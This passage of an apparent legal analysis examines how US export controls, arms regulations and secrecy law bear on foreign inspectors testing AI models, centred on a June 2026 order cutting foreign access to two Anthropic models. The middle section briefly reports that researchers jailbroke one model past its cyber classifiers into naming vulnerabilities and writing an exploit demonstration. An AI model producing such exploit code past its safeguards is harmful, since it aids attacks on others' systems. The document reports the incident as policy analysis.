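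The third group of restrictions depends on how the recipient will use the item. An exporter needs a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knows that the recipient will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles, with exceptions for some allied countries. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. An inspector who tests whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is not making a weapon, so the rule shouldn't stop the test. But the developer would want a written description of the tests and assurances about who would see any dangerous results.

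BIS's 2020 rule on the Chinese armed forces, and on companies that support them, covers only items on a specific list, which excludes EAR99 technology. A stricter 2021 rule on military-intelligence services in China and several other countries covers everything subject to the EAR. A developer that expected an inspector to pass the weights to such a service would therefore need a licence, whatever the stated purpose of the visit.

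BIS can also send a single company a letter requiring a licence for exports that the published rules allow without one, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Published weights and free speech

None of these EAR restrictions covers the export of weights that a developer has already published, because published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. Technology and software generally count as published once the public can get them and is free to pass them on, and posting a file on an open website is enough. If a developer lets anyone download a model but forbids them to share it, the model may not count as published.

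The exclusion also covers only weights that the public can get. Inspectors of an open-weight model may want earlier checkpoints, or a version from before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. These are usually unpublished, so the developer has to treat them like any other closed weights.

As a result, a developer may be free to release its model to the whole world, yet need a licence to give one copy to a careful inspector. Publishing the model would remove the licensing problem in case C, but it would also make the model available to everyone the inspectors were worried about.

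BIS wrote in 2025 that exempting open weights was consistent with its general practice, but that practice could change. In 2020 BIS narrowed the publication exclusion for computer files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun, and it could try the same with weights. It would then have to contend with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak.

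The closest precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion over what they could publish. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the court never reheard it. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

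Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does, because people don't use weights to explain ideas to each other. The judges in Bernstein's case also expressly left open whether their reasoning extended to object code. The government could argue that it is regulating what weights do when run. Open-weight developers could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and that a paper about a model is much less useful without the model. A court might well accept that publishing weights deserves some protection and still allow a narrow control on the most dangerous models. Requiring a licence before publishing any large model would be much harder to defend.

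The free-speech argument is weaker for private inspections, because a developer that shows unpublished weights to one official under a confidentiality agreement is not addressing the public. The purpose of the agreement is to keep the material out of public discussion.

### Cases B and C

In case B, a Chinese citizen on the agency's staff examines weights and source code at an American developer's office. If BIS had enforced 4E091, the 2025 entry, and if viewing the weights counted as a release, the developer would have needed a licence to show them and would probably not have got one. The entry covered only parameters, not source code.

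Today the visit probably needs no licence. Showing the inspector source code, at least, is still a deemed export to China, but companies can generally release EAR99 technology and source code to Chinese citizens without a licence. The developer should check whether any of the code falls under another entry, such as those for encryption, and should keep the inspector away from technical documents about controlled chips. It also has to ask who else might receive what the inspector learns. If a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had lent the inspector to the agency and expected a report, the developer might in effect be exporting to the laboratory.

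Case C has changed even more. Under the 2025 rule, sending weights above the threshold to Vienna required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Now the developer can probably send them without a licence, as long as no one involved, including the agency, is a barred party and the developer has no reason to expect a forbidden use. The agency would have to apply the same checks before passing the weights to anyone else.

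The developer would be wise to check the rules again on the day it sends the file. BIS issued both the 2025 rule and its replacement as interim final rules, which take effect before BIS considers public comments. The November rule became binding three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS could add a new entry for weights just as quickly, after the developer signs the agreement but before the copy leaves the United States.

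## Government orders and requests addressed to single developers

The government can send a developer a letter requiring it to get a licence, even if the published rules don't require one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing them. In September the White House asked developers to withhold other new models from the institute, and they complied.

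### How an is-informed letter works

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that the published rules allow without one. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately. Several provisions of the EAR allow such letters, each for a particular danger, such as missiles or foreign military intelligence. The company can still apply for a licence in the usual way.

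Letters appeal to BIS mainly because they are fast. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a letter lets BIS skip notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and the public responds. Before 2026, BIS had used letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) mentions letters that the chip designer Nvidia received as recently as 2025.

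BIS can also skip much of the consultation inside government when it sends a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). Because BIS writes only to the company, a foreign inspector may not learn of a letter until their login stops working.

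### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Britain's institute was among the outside bodies that had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

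Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce.

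Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. It would last until BIS sent another letter.

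Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the letter did not bar Americans from using them.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of approved customers.

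### Who lost access, and how it came back

Every customer lost both models, including the foreign governments and private evaluators that used them. The best-documented case among foreign testers is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was "actively evaluating the systems" when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026) reports that by the following Monday the British prime minister's office was lobbying for an exemption. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

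The first exemptions did not help any of these governments. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an American power company could therefore have used Mythos, while a British government tester could not. The requirement for Fable did not change, even though Fable had stronger safeguards than Mythos.

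Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable returned to users around the world the next day. Mythos went first to the American organizations. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the conditions attached to the withdrawal. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane's lawyers are not neutral, because they had represented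 a customer that sued over the order, but Lutnick's words support their view that the withdrawal was conditional.

Anthropic gives a more detailed account of its promises. It says it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also offered American officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for the work. The published commitments don't mention foreign testers. The "protocols" for future releases might cover them, but the exact terms are secret.

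### The legal argument for the order

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a foreign military-intelligence service or serve its purposes.

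Neither power mentions AI models or network services. To stop a tester in London from querying Fable, the government has to show that the model is an item the law covers, that using it over a network counts as exporting or releasing it, and that at least one of the two powers applies to foreigners everywhere.

**The model as a controlled item.** Section 744.22 covers anything subject to the EAR, so it didn't matter that BIS was not enforcing its list entry for weights. But the model still had to qualify as technology or software. Mayer Brown points out that even the 2025 rule controlled only weights, while Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Lutnick also didn't identify what the models were technology for.

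The government's best reply is that a model is useless without its weights, so an order about the model is at least an order about its weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export-control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. This seems enough to support a narrower order covering Anthropic's foreign engineers and any inspector who wanted a copy of the weights. It gives little support for an order covering people who only type questions, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

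Harvard Law Review raises another objection, that Fable might be exempt as published software because so many people could use it. This looks weak, since Fable's customers received only its answers, not the model. But the government can't rely heavily on that reply without damaging its own case, because if customers never received the model, it is hard to see how Anthropic released it to them.

The government's argument is weakest where it treats network access as a release. That conflicts with the advisory opinions in which BIS treated remote use of software as a service. It is also hard to reconcile with the explanation BIS gave when it revised its definitions in 2016. Harvard Law Review quotes the agency as writing that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. Fable's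 users don't see its weights, architecture or source code even briefly.

The strongest reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. If distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, the government can argue that selling answers slowly hands over the technology.

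Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to object code, which the EAR exclude from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The analogy works well for a foreigner in California but less well for one in London, because sending object code abroad is an export, though someone who uses a program remotely doesn't receive the object code either. In any case, distillation takes far more questions than most safety tests, and a developer can limit how many a tester sends, so the distillation argument applies better to anonymous customers than to a known inspector.

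The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and an answer plainly reaches the person who asked for it. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could justify so broad a ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. That argument is stronger against a tester who uses a version with the filters switched off.

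Officials could also cite the text of the Act, available on GovInfo, the government's publishing service. It directs the President to control exports "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", and a subscription is a transaction. But that passage applies only to exports, reexports and transfers, so it does not settle whether a subscription involves any of them.

A government letter can require a licence for an export, but it can't make an activity an export if it isn't one already. If BIS's old opinions were right, Anthropic could have argued that the order covered copies of the models but not ordinary use of them. Few companies would try that argument with 90 minutes to decide and under threat of prosecution.

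Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, including citizens of countries outside that set, such as Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

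The reply is that a rule covering only Russian addresses would be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence service could use a front company in Portugal. Section 744.22 covers this risk of diversion, which means an item reaching a forbidden user through someone else. That risk is a fairly good reason to check unknown customers in friendly countries, but a poor reason to shut out an allied government's own testing institute. Section 744.22 also allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", a phrase that fits poorly with a requirement covering every export to every foreigner.

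Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it is the better basis for a worldwide order. It also gives telling a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves several departments and public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis he claimed to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

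In July, Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't settle what the department must do before it can use section 4817. The government could point out that BIS asked for public comment on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but a court might not accept that such a general request identified two models released eight years later.

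Overall, the government would have a reasonable case for an order about weights but a weak one for an order about network access. It had other legal options, though each has drawbacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above some technical threshold in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that every developer would at least know which models were controlled. Treasury sanctions can cover services directly, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes the sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify.

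### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. Legion claimed that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime.

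According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The obvious problem with that claim is that the protection for such materials is in the emergency-powers law, while Lutnick had relied on export-control law. Legion's best argument was probably the one about the Export Control Reform Act, because it raised the question of whether network access is an export at all.

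Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on its claims. Someone else could bring the same claims against a future order, but the order would have to last long enough for a judge to rule on it. Lutnick's withdrawal came only a week after Legion filed its complaint.

### How officials defend the power

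Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the order a reluctant last resort. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

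Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but others agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

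Kessler defended the order in Congress in more general terms. According to S&P Global, he denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it and said that officials had weighed for themselves how dangerous it would be for the models to spread. When a Republican member asked whether the agency should write rules in advance instead of relying on enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies that stay out of the voluntary review scheme now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

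The case for giving the government some such power is stronger than the case for this use of it. If a released model could help people break into power grids, officials would want to stop it immediately and could not wait for notice and comment. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly complained that the administration increasingly sets policy in private letters to single companies.

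### The September request about British testing

Within weeks, Britain's institute again had trouble getting access, this time without an export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organizations had been given access, according to a Financial Times report summarized in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get either company's next models. The White House had asked developers to hold back new models until American agencies finished reviewing them.

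By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision to keep British officials from testing advanced American models, as Butcher reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), citing The Telegraph.

There is no sign that the White House invoked any law, although Butcher's headline calls this a ban. As far as is known, the White House made a request, with no licence requirement, no is-informed letter and no penalty for refusing. Under the published export rules, a developer could have ignored the request and let the institute keep testing its models over the network.

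Developers had good reasons to comply anyway. Kessler had explained what BIS could do to companies that acted on their own. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises. In the summer, HSF Kramer had doubted that the review scheme was really voluntary, given what had just happened to Anthropic, and the same doubt applies to the September request.

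In some ways an informal request is harder for an inspector to deal with than a formal order. When the law requires a licence, the developer can apply for one, and a customer such as Legion can ask a judge to cancel the requirement. After a request, the developer has nothing to apply for, and a court probably has no order to set aside.

The institute's access still depends on the developers' willingness to give it. The October reversal did not give the institute a right to test anything. A University of Surrey paper on the June shutdown recommends that countries "negotiate access guarantees between governments" instead of relying on commercial contracts, according to the university's press release.

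### Case A, and what changes for the others

Under the published rules, the developer in case A can normally let the tester in London query its model without a licence. But if the government's reading of the law was right, Anthropic needed a licence to give the tester either Fable or Mythos between 12 and 30 June. It made no difference that the tester was an official of a close ally or that the institute had already worked on Fable's safeguards.

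Lutnick's letter invited licence applications, so a licence was possible in theory. The House members asked him what criteria and timetable the department would use to judge applications, which suggests that nobody outside it knew. Testers typically have only a week or so for a pre-release test, so a licence of uncertain timing is of little use to them. The annex to the second letter worked better because it exempted whole organizations by name, including their foreign employees. If BIS issued a similar order, it could protect case A by adding the institute to such a list.

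In September the developer would have needed no licence, and the tester would still have had no access to the newest models. In case A, therefore, the developer is free to give access unless BIS has written to it, but in practice it might also wait for the White House's approval. The tester can't check either point from public documents, so before a test begins, the institute would do well to ask the developer to tell it at once if the government intervenes.

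An order like the one in June would have a stronger legal basis in cases B and C, because letting the inspector read source code in case B fits the ordinary meaning of "release", and sending a copy of the weights to Vienna in case C fits the ordinary meaning of "export". A single letter could therefore require a licence for either inspection, even if the weights and the code are not on any control list.

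## When US arms regulations and secrecy law apply

Most AI models fall outside the ITAR, the State Department's rules on arms. But a model that a company trains for an army can fall within them, and so can some of the answers an ordinary model gives. This matters a lot to an inspector, because companies can send unlisted civilian items to most countries without a licence, but every export under the ITAR, even to Canada or Britain, needs the State Department's approval unless an exemption covers it. The developer normally has to apply, because a foreign person generally cannot receive an export licence.

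### Defense articles, technical data and defense services

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) set the current layout of the definitions, and Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120* reproduces them. A defense article is anything on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories. A drawing or a computer file can be a defense article.

Technical data is mainly information "required for" designing, making, operating, testing, repairing or modifying a defense article. The definition in eCFR's *Technical data* also covers classified information about a defense article and software directly related to one. It excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing information, and anything in the public domain.

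The ITAR's "technical data" is the military counterpart of the EAR's "technology", but the ITAR has no equivalent to the EAR's exemption for object code. Technical data includes software of every kind, and the ITAR lists "algorithms" and "logic flow" as examples of software. If a model's weights are closely enough tied to a weapon, the developer therefore gains little by arguing that they are object code rather than source code.

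The ITAR also define public information more narrowly than the EAR. Under the EAR, a file on an open website usually counts as published. The ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents, open conferences, and public release in any form after the responsible American agency has approved it, but the list does not include websites. A tank manual leaked to an internet forum may therefore still be technical data, and a training set collected from the web may contain it. The exclusion for fundamental research covers only work at accredited American universities, so it does not help a British government tester or a private evaluator.

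A defense service is help that a foreign person receives with a defense article, including help testing or using it. eCFR's *Defense service* covers help given in the United States or abroad. The helper need not hand over any controlled information. In a December 2025 rule, published by GovInfo, the State Department explained that it regulates such help partly to control where American expertise goes, "even if no technical data is transferred".

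This weakens the main legal advantage of service access, which is that BIS's old opinions did not treat remote use of a program as an export of software. An American engineer who helps a foreign tester run experiments on a military model over a network is helping a foreign person test a defense article. It is less clear whether a developer is "furnishing assistance" if it only provides a login and its staff give no help.

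Under the ITAR, a recipient's intended use of an item is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the item is controlled, so an inspector's peaceful purpose does not remove the controls.

### Nationality, foreign products and China

Under the ITAR, showing technical data to one inspector can be an export to several countries at once, because past citizenships count as well as present ones.

| Inspector | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
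|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Austria | Austria | China and Austria |
| Former Iranian citizen, now Swedish | Sweden | Iran and Sweden |
| French citizen who gave up Russian citizenship before becoming French | France | Russia and France |
| Chinese citizen with an American green card | None (not an export) | None (not an export) |

A citizenship that someone gave up 30 years ago is a poor guide to whom they would show a document today. Regulators may consider it partly because it is easy to ask about. An international agency that hires an inspector with a Swedish passport may therefore still face restrictions if the inspector used to be a citizen of another country.

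The ITAR also continue to control a defense article after someone builds it into a product that is not on the Munitions List. If a British company put an American military model inside its own drone software, it would need American approval to sell the software to India, however small a part the model played. The EAR, by contrast, generally don't apply to foreign goods that contain only a small amount of American content. An inspectorate could run into the same problem as the British company with its own tools, for example if it built test questions from one developer's controlled data and wanted to use them in another country.

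The State Department hardly ever approves licences for some countries. Its policy is to refuse them for China, Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, according to the January 2025 text on FindLaw. It also refuses them for a longer list, including Russia, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as peacekeeping or government space projects. A July 2025 rule on GovInfo revised seven country entries, though not China's. Holland & Knight's *From Denial To Due Diligence* (2026) reports that the State Department has since ended its policy of denial for Ethiopia.

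A company needs written approval before it can even make a detailed proposal to these countries or to anyone acting for them. Anyone who knows of a proposed transfer must tell the State Department immediately. Most exemptions available for other countries do not apply to these.

### A general model with no military customer

The Munitions List appears to have no entry for general-purpose AI models. Some entries cover anything "specially designed" for a weapon or other listed item, which in principle can include software. But the ITAR exclude software that a company developed for general purposes. They also exclude software that it developed knowing that both military and civilian products would use it, so selling a general model to the Pentagon does not by itself put the model on the list.

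To rely on either exclusion, the developer has to be able to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as contracts and marketing plans. An AI company that has never thought of itself as an arms maker may not have kept its records with this requirement in mind.

The State Department could still add a general model to the Munitions List under Category XXI, a holding category for items that no other entry covers but that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage". Officials consider how well the item performs and what controls other countries apply to it, and the Defense Department must agree to the designation. Such a designation is plausible, since the Commerce Department treated two Anthropic models as a military-intelligence risk in June 2026, and until 1996 the Munitions List covered most strong encryption software, including ordinary commercial programs.

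A Category XXI designation would be more restrictive than the June letter, since it would trigger the ITAR's nationality rule and policy on China. It would also be harder to challenge, because eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* treats arms-control decisions as foreign-affairs functions exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to contest agency decisions. A developer might still bring a constitutional claim.

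### A model fine-tuned on controlled weapons data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its general model for the US Army on a tank's drawings and repair records, so that the model can help mechanics find faults. The records are unclassified but controlled technical data, so letting a foreign inspector read them counts as a release.

The weights are probably technical data too. The developer made them to help people repair a defense article, so they are directly related to that article if they count as software, and plausibly "required for" its repair if they count as information. Because models memorize some of their training data, the weights may also contain parts of the records almost word for word, and the ITAR cover technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form". Practising lawyers still treat the point as unsettled. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a 2026 article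 for defence companies, poses the question of whether weights and training data count as technical data.

One objection is that a model does not store documents as separate files. Training slightly changes billions of numbers, and afterwards nobody can identify which ones encode the information about the tank. This objection has some force for a general model trained on a few controlled pages among billions of harmless ones. It is weak for the tank model, because the Army paid for fine-tuning specifically so that the model could supply the information in the records.

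Fine-tuning a model leaves earlier copies unchanged, so the developer can show an inspector the general model under the EAR and withhold only the Army's version. The general model would be a reasonable substitute for many safety questions, but inspecting it would not show whether military training had made the model more dangerous.

A developer that is unsure whether an item is on the Munitions List can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The department consults the Defense and Commerce departments and gives a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it has not given a final answer after 45 days, the developer may ask for faster processing. A developer would have to send its request well before an inspection.

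### A general model that can write controlled information

The Law Reform Institute's tests suggested that a general model may be able to write out weapons information even though nobody trained it for military work. Just Security cites those tests to argue that some outputs are already subject to the ITAR. The definition of technical data depends on what the information is needed for, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote a working guidance design. Civil liability for export violations is also strict, so a developer could be liable for an answer that it never saw and had tried to prevent.

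The objection that much of what a model writes is already public is weaker under the ITAR than under the EAR, because the ITAR's public-domain exclusion is narrower. A better objection is that the model's answers may be wrong. To count as technical data, information has to be required for designing or building a weapon, and a wrong answer isn't. The tests showed only that the answers looked like technical data to an expert. But this objection helps a developer little, since the developer would have to check a dangerous answer for errors before relying on it, and a design with one mistake may still be mostly right.

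There are also practical objections. An expert may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the answer depends on the reader's nationality, which users can lie about. A developer that blocked every topic close to a controlled one would make its model useless to many students and engineers, while Chinese developers would face no such restriction. Just Security accepts these points and asks the government to concentrate on the most sensitive areas. They are good reasons to change the rules, but they don't show that outputs fall outside the current ones.

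The harder question for inspections is whether a model's ability to write controlled information makes its weights controlled. If it does, every capable general model is a defense article, and sending a copy to the agency in Vienna requires the State Department's approval. The definition of a defense article gives this reading some support because it includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data", though the drafters presumably had physical models in mind.

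A rocket engineer can also produce technical data on request, and the law controls what the engineer tells foreigners without treating the engineer as a munition. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike an engineer, can be copied and questioned in private. Still, a rule that covered every item from which a skilled user could extract a weapon design would also cover a good deal of ordinary engineering software. The case for controlling particular answers is fairly strong, but a general model's ability to produce them is a weak reason to control its weights.

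The State Department has not settled either point. Just Security found no authoritative guidance from the department on AI outputs, and none appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The closest is an August 2026 rule about software for analysing intelligence. The State Department (2026) was concerned that exporters might read a revised entry, Category XI(b), as excluding some software that the department had always controlled. It therefore kept older wording, which covers systems that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum, for another two years from 30 August, according to KPMG's *U.S. State Department extends temporary modification of USML Category XI(b)* (2026). A model that a company built to interpret intercepted radio signals for a spy agency could well fall under that entry, but the rule doesn't help settle how chatbots are treated.

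### Classified information and nuclear secrets

Secrecy law restricts disclosure separately from export controls. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an export licence does not declassify it. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, a company may send classified technical data abroad only by following the procedures in the government's industrial security manual, and the recipient must sign a certificate promising not to pass it on.

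The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate rules for nuclear weapons. It restricts a category called Restricted Data, which is roughly information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material. The ITAR prohibit transferring this information except as the Act authorizes, so an ordinary State Department licence is not enough.

The US government considers Restricted Data "born secret", meaning it is secret whoever produces it, even if no official has marked it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article, pieced together from public sources and interviews, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so higher courts never ruled on the theory. The same issue would arise if a language model assembled a weapon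 design from published physics, or if a tester saved that answer.

Secrecy can therefore cover the results of a test even when the model itself is unclassified. If American officials lend a developer classified questions to test its model, the graded answers may be classified too, because marking an answer correct can itself reveal information. Many guesses about bomb design are in print, and a government expert who marks one as correct reveals which to believe. A foreign inspector might be free to query the model but unable to see the results of the American government's own test.

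### A military version of case B, and exemptions for allies

In a military version of case B, the agency's Chinese inspector visits an American developer to examine the tank-repair model, its source code and the Army's records. All of this is probably technical data, and letting the inspector read it on a screen is a release. Staff who explain how to run the model would also be furnishing a defense service. The developer would need approval from the State Department, whose policy is to refuse because the release counts as an export to China. The same inspector could probably examine the developer's civilian model without a licence.

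Permanent residency in Austria would change the answer under the EAR but not under the ITAR. A US green card would change it under both, because neither treats US permanent residents as foreign persons.

If the agency sent a British inspector who had never held another nationality, the policy on China would not apply. The developer would still need a licence, because the ITAR count international organizations as foreign persons.

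Once the agency had a licence, a further exemption might let it share the data among its staff. LegalFix's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* gives the 2019 wording, which lets an approved foreign organization, expressly including an international one, pass unclassified technical data to employees of other nationalities without seeking approval for each. A security clearance from the host government is one way to qualify. It is doubtful whether the exemption would cover Chinese staff. It overrides the rest of part 126, which contains the list of refused countries, but a general rule in part 120 bars the use of exemptions for exports to those countries. A careful agency would get the State Department's view in writing before relying on the exemption.

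Britain and Australia have a much better exemption. Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, many transfers among the two countries and the United States need no licence. The recipient can be a British national government department or agency, which should include the AI Security Institute, or a private organization that the governments have vetted. More than 700 British and Australian organizations had passed this vetting by December 2025. The American party must be registered with the State Department as an arms manufacturer or exporter, and the transfer must stay within the three countries.

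Therefore, a tester from the British institute could probably examine the tank model at the developer's office without a licence. The international agency could not use the exemption, even if it sent a British employee, because it is neither a government department of one of the three countries nor, presumably, a vetted organization.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* gives a long list of items excluded from the exemption, including most missile technology, chemical and biological warfare agents, articles related to nuclear weapons, some classified intelligence systems, and anything in Category XXI unless the State Department has specifically allowed it. Over three months of monitoring, the department found excluded items in about 18% of licence requests for the two countries. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for an arms licence but longer than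 the week or so that outside testers often get.

The American government may itself have to arrange the visit for a military inspection by people of several nationalities. eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government* exempts some transfers that an American agency makes or orders. DTSA's *DoD Exemption Guidelines Summary*, a Defense Department document, says a 2019 amendment broadened this exemption, which can cover hardware, services and technical data going to foreign parties. Parts of the exemption remain available even for countries on the denial list.

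The British exemption may also matter in case A, where the tester in London queries a general model. If the model's answers can be technical data, the developer might want the exemption to cover them, but it would first have to register as an arms exporter, which few chatbot makers would want to do. The exclusions would also make the exemption less useful, because they cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are among the subjects that safety testers most want to ask about. The developer's American staff could instead run the most sensitive questions and give the tester only the scores, which normally reveal no design. However, the tester would have to trust the developer's grading, and even the scores might be secret for questions about nuclear weapons.

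## Rules on moving training data abroad in China, the United States and Europe

Export controls matter less for training data than for weights and code, because most training data is ordinary text and images rather than technology. The usual obstacle is the information the data contains about people, companies and places. China has the most elaborate rules on sending such information abroad. The United States has a newer and narrower rule aimed at six countries, and European law sets conditions for sending personal data abroad.

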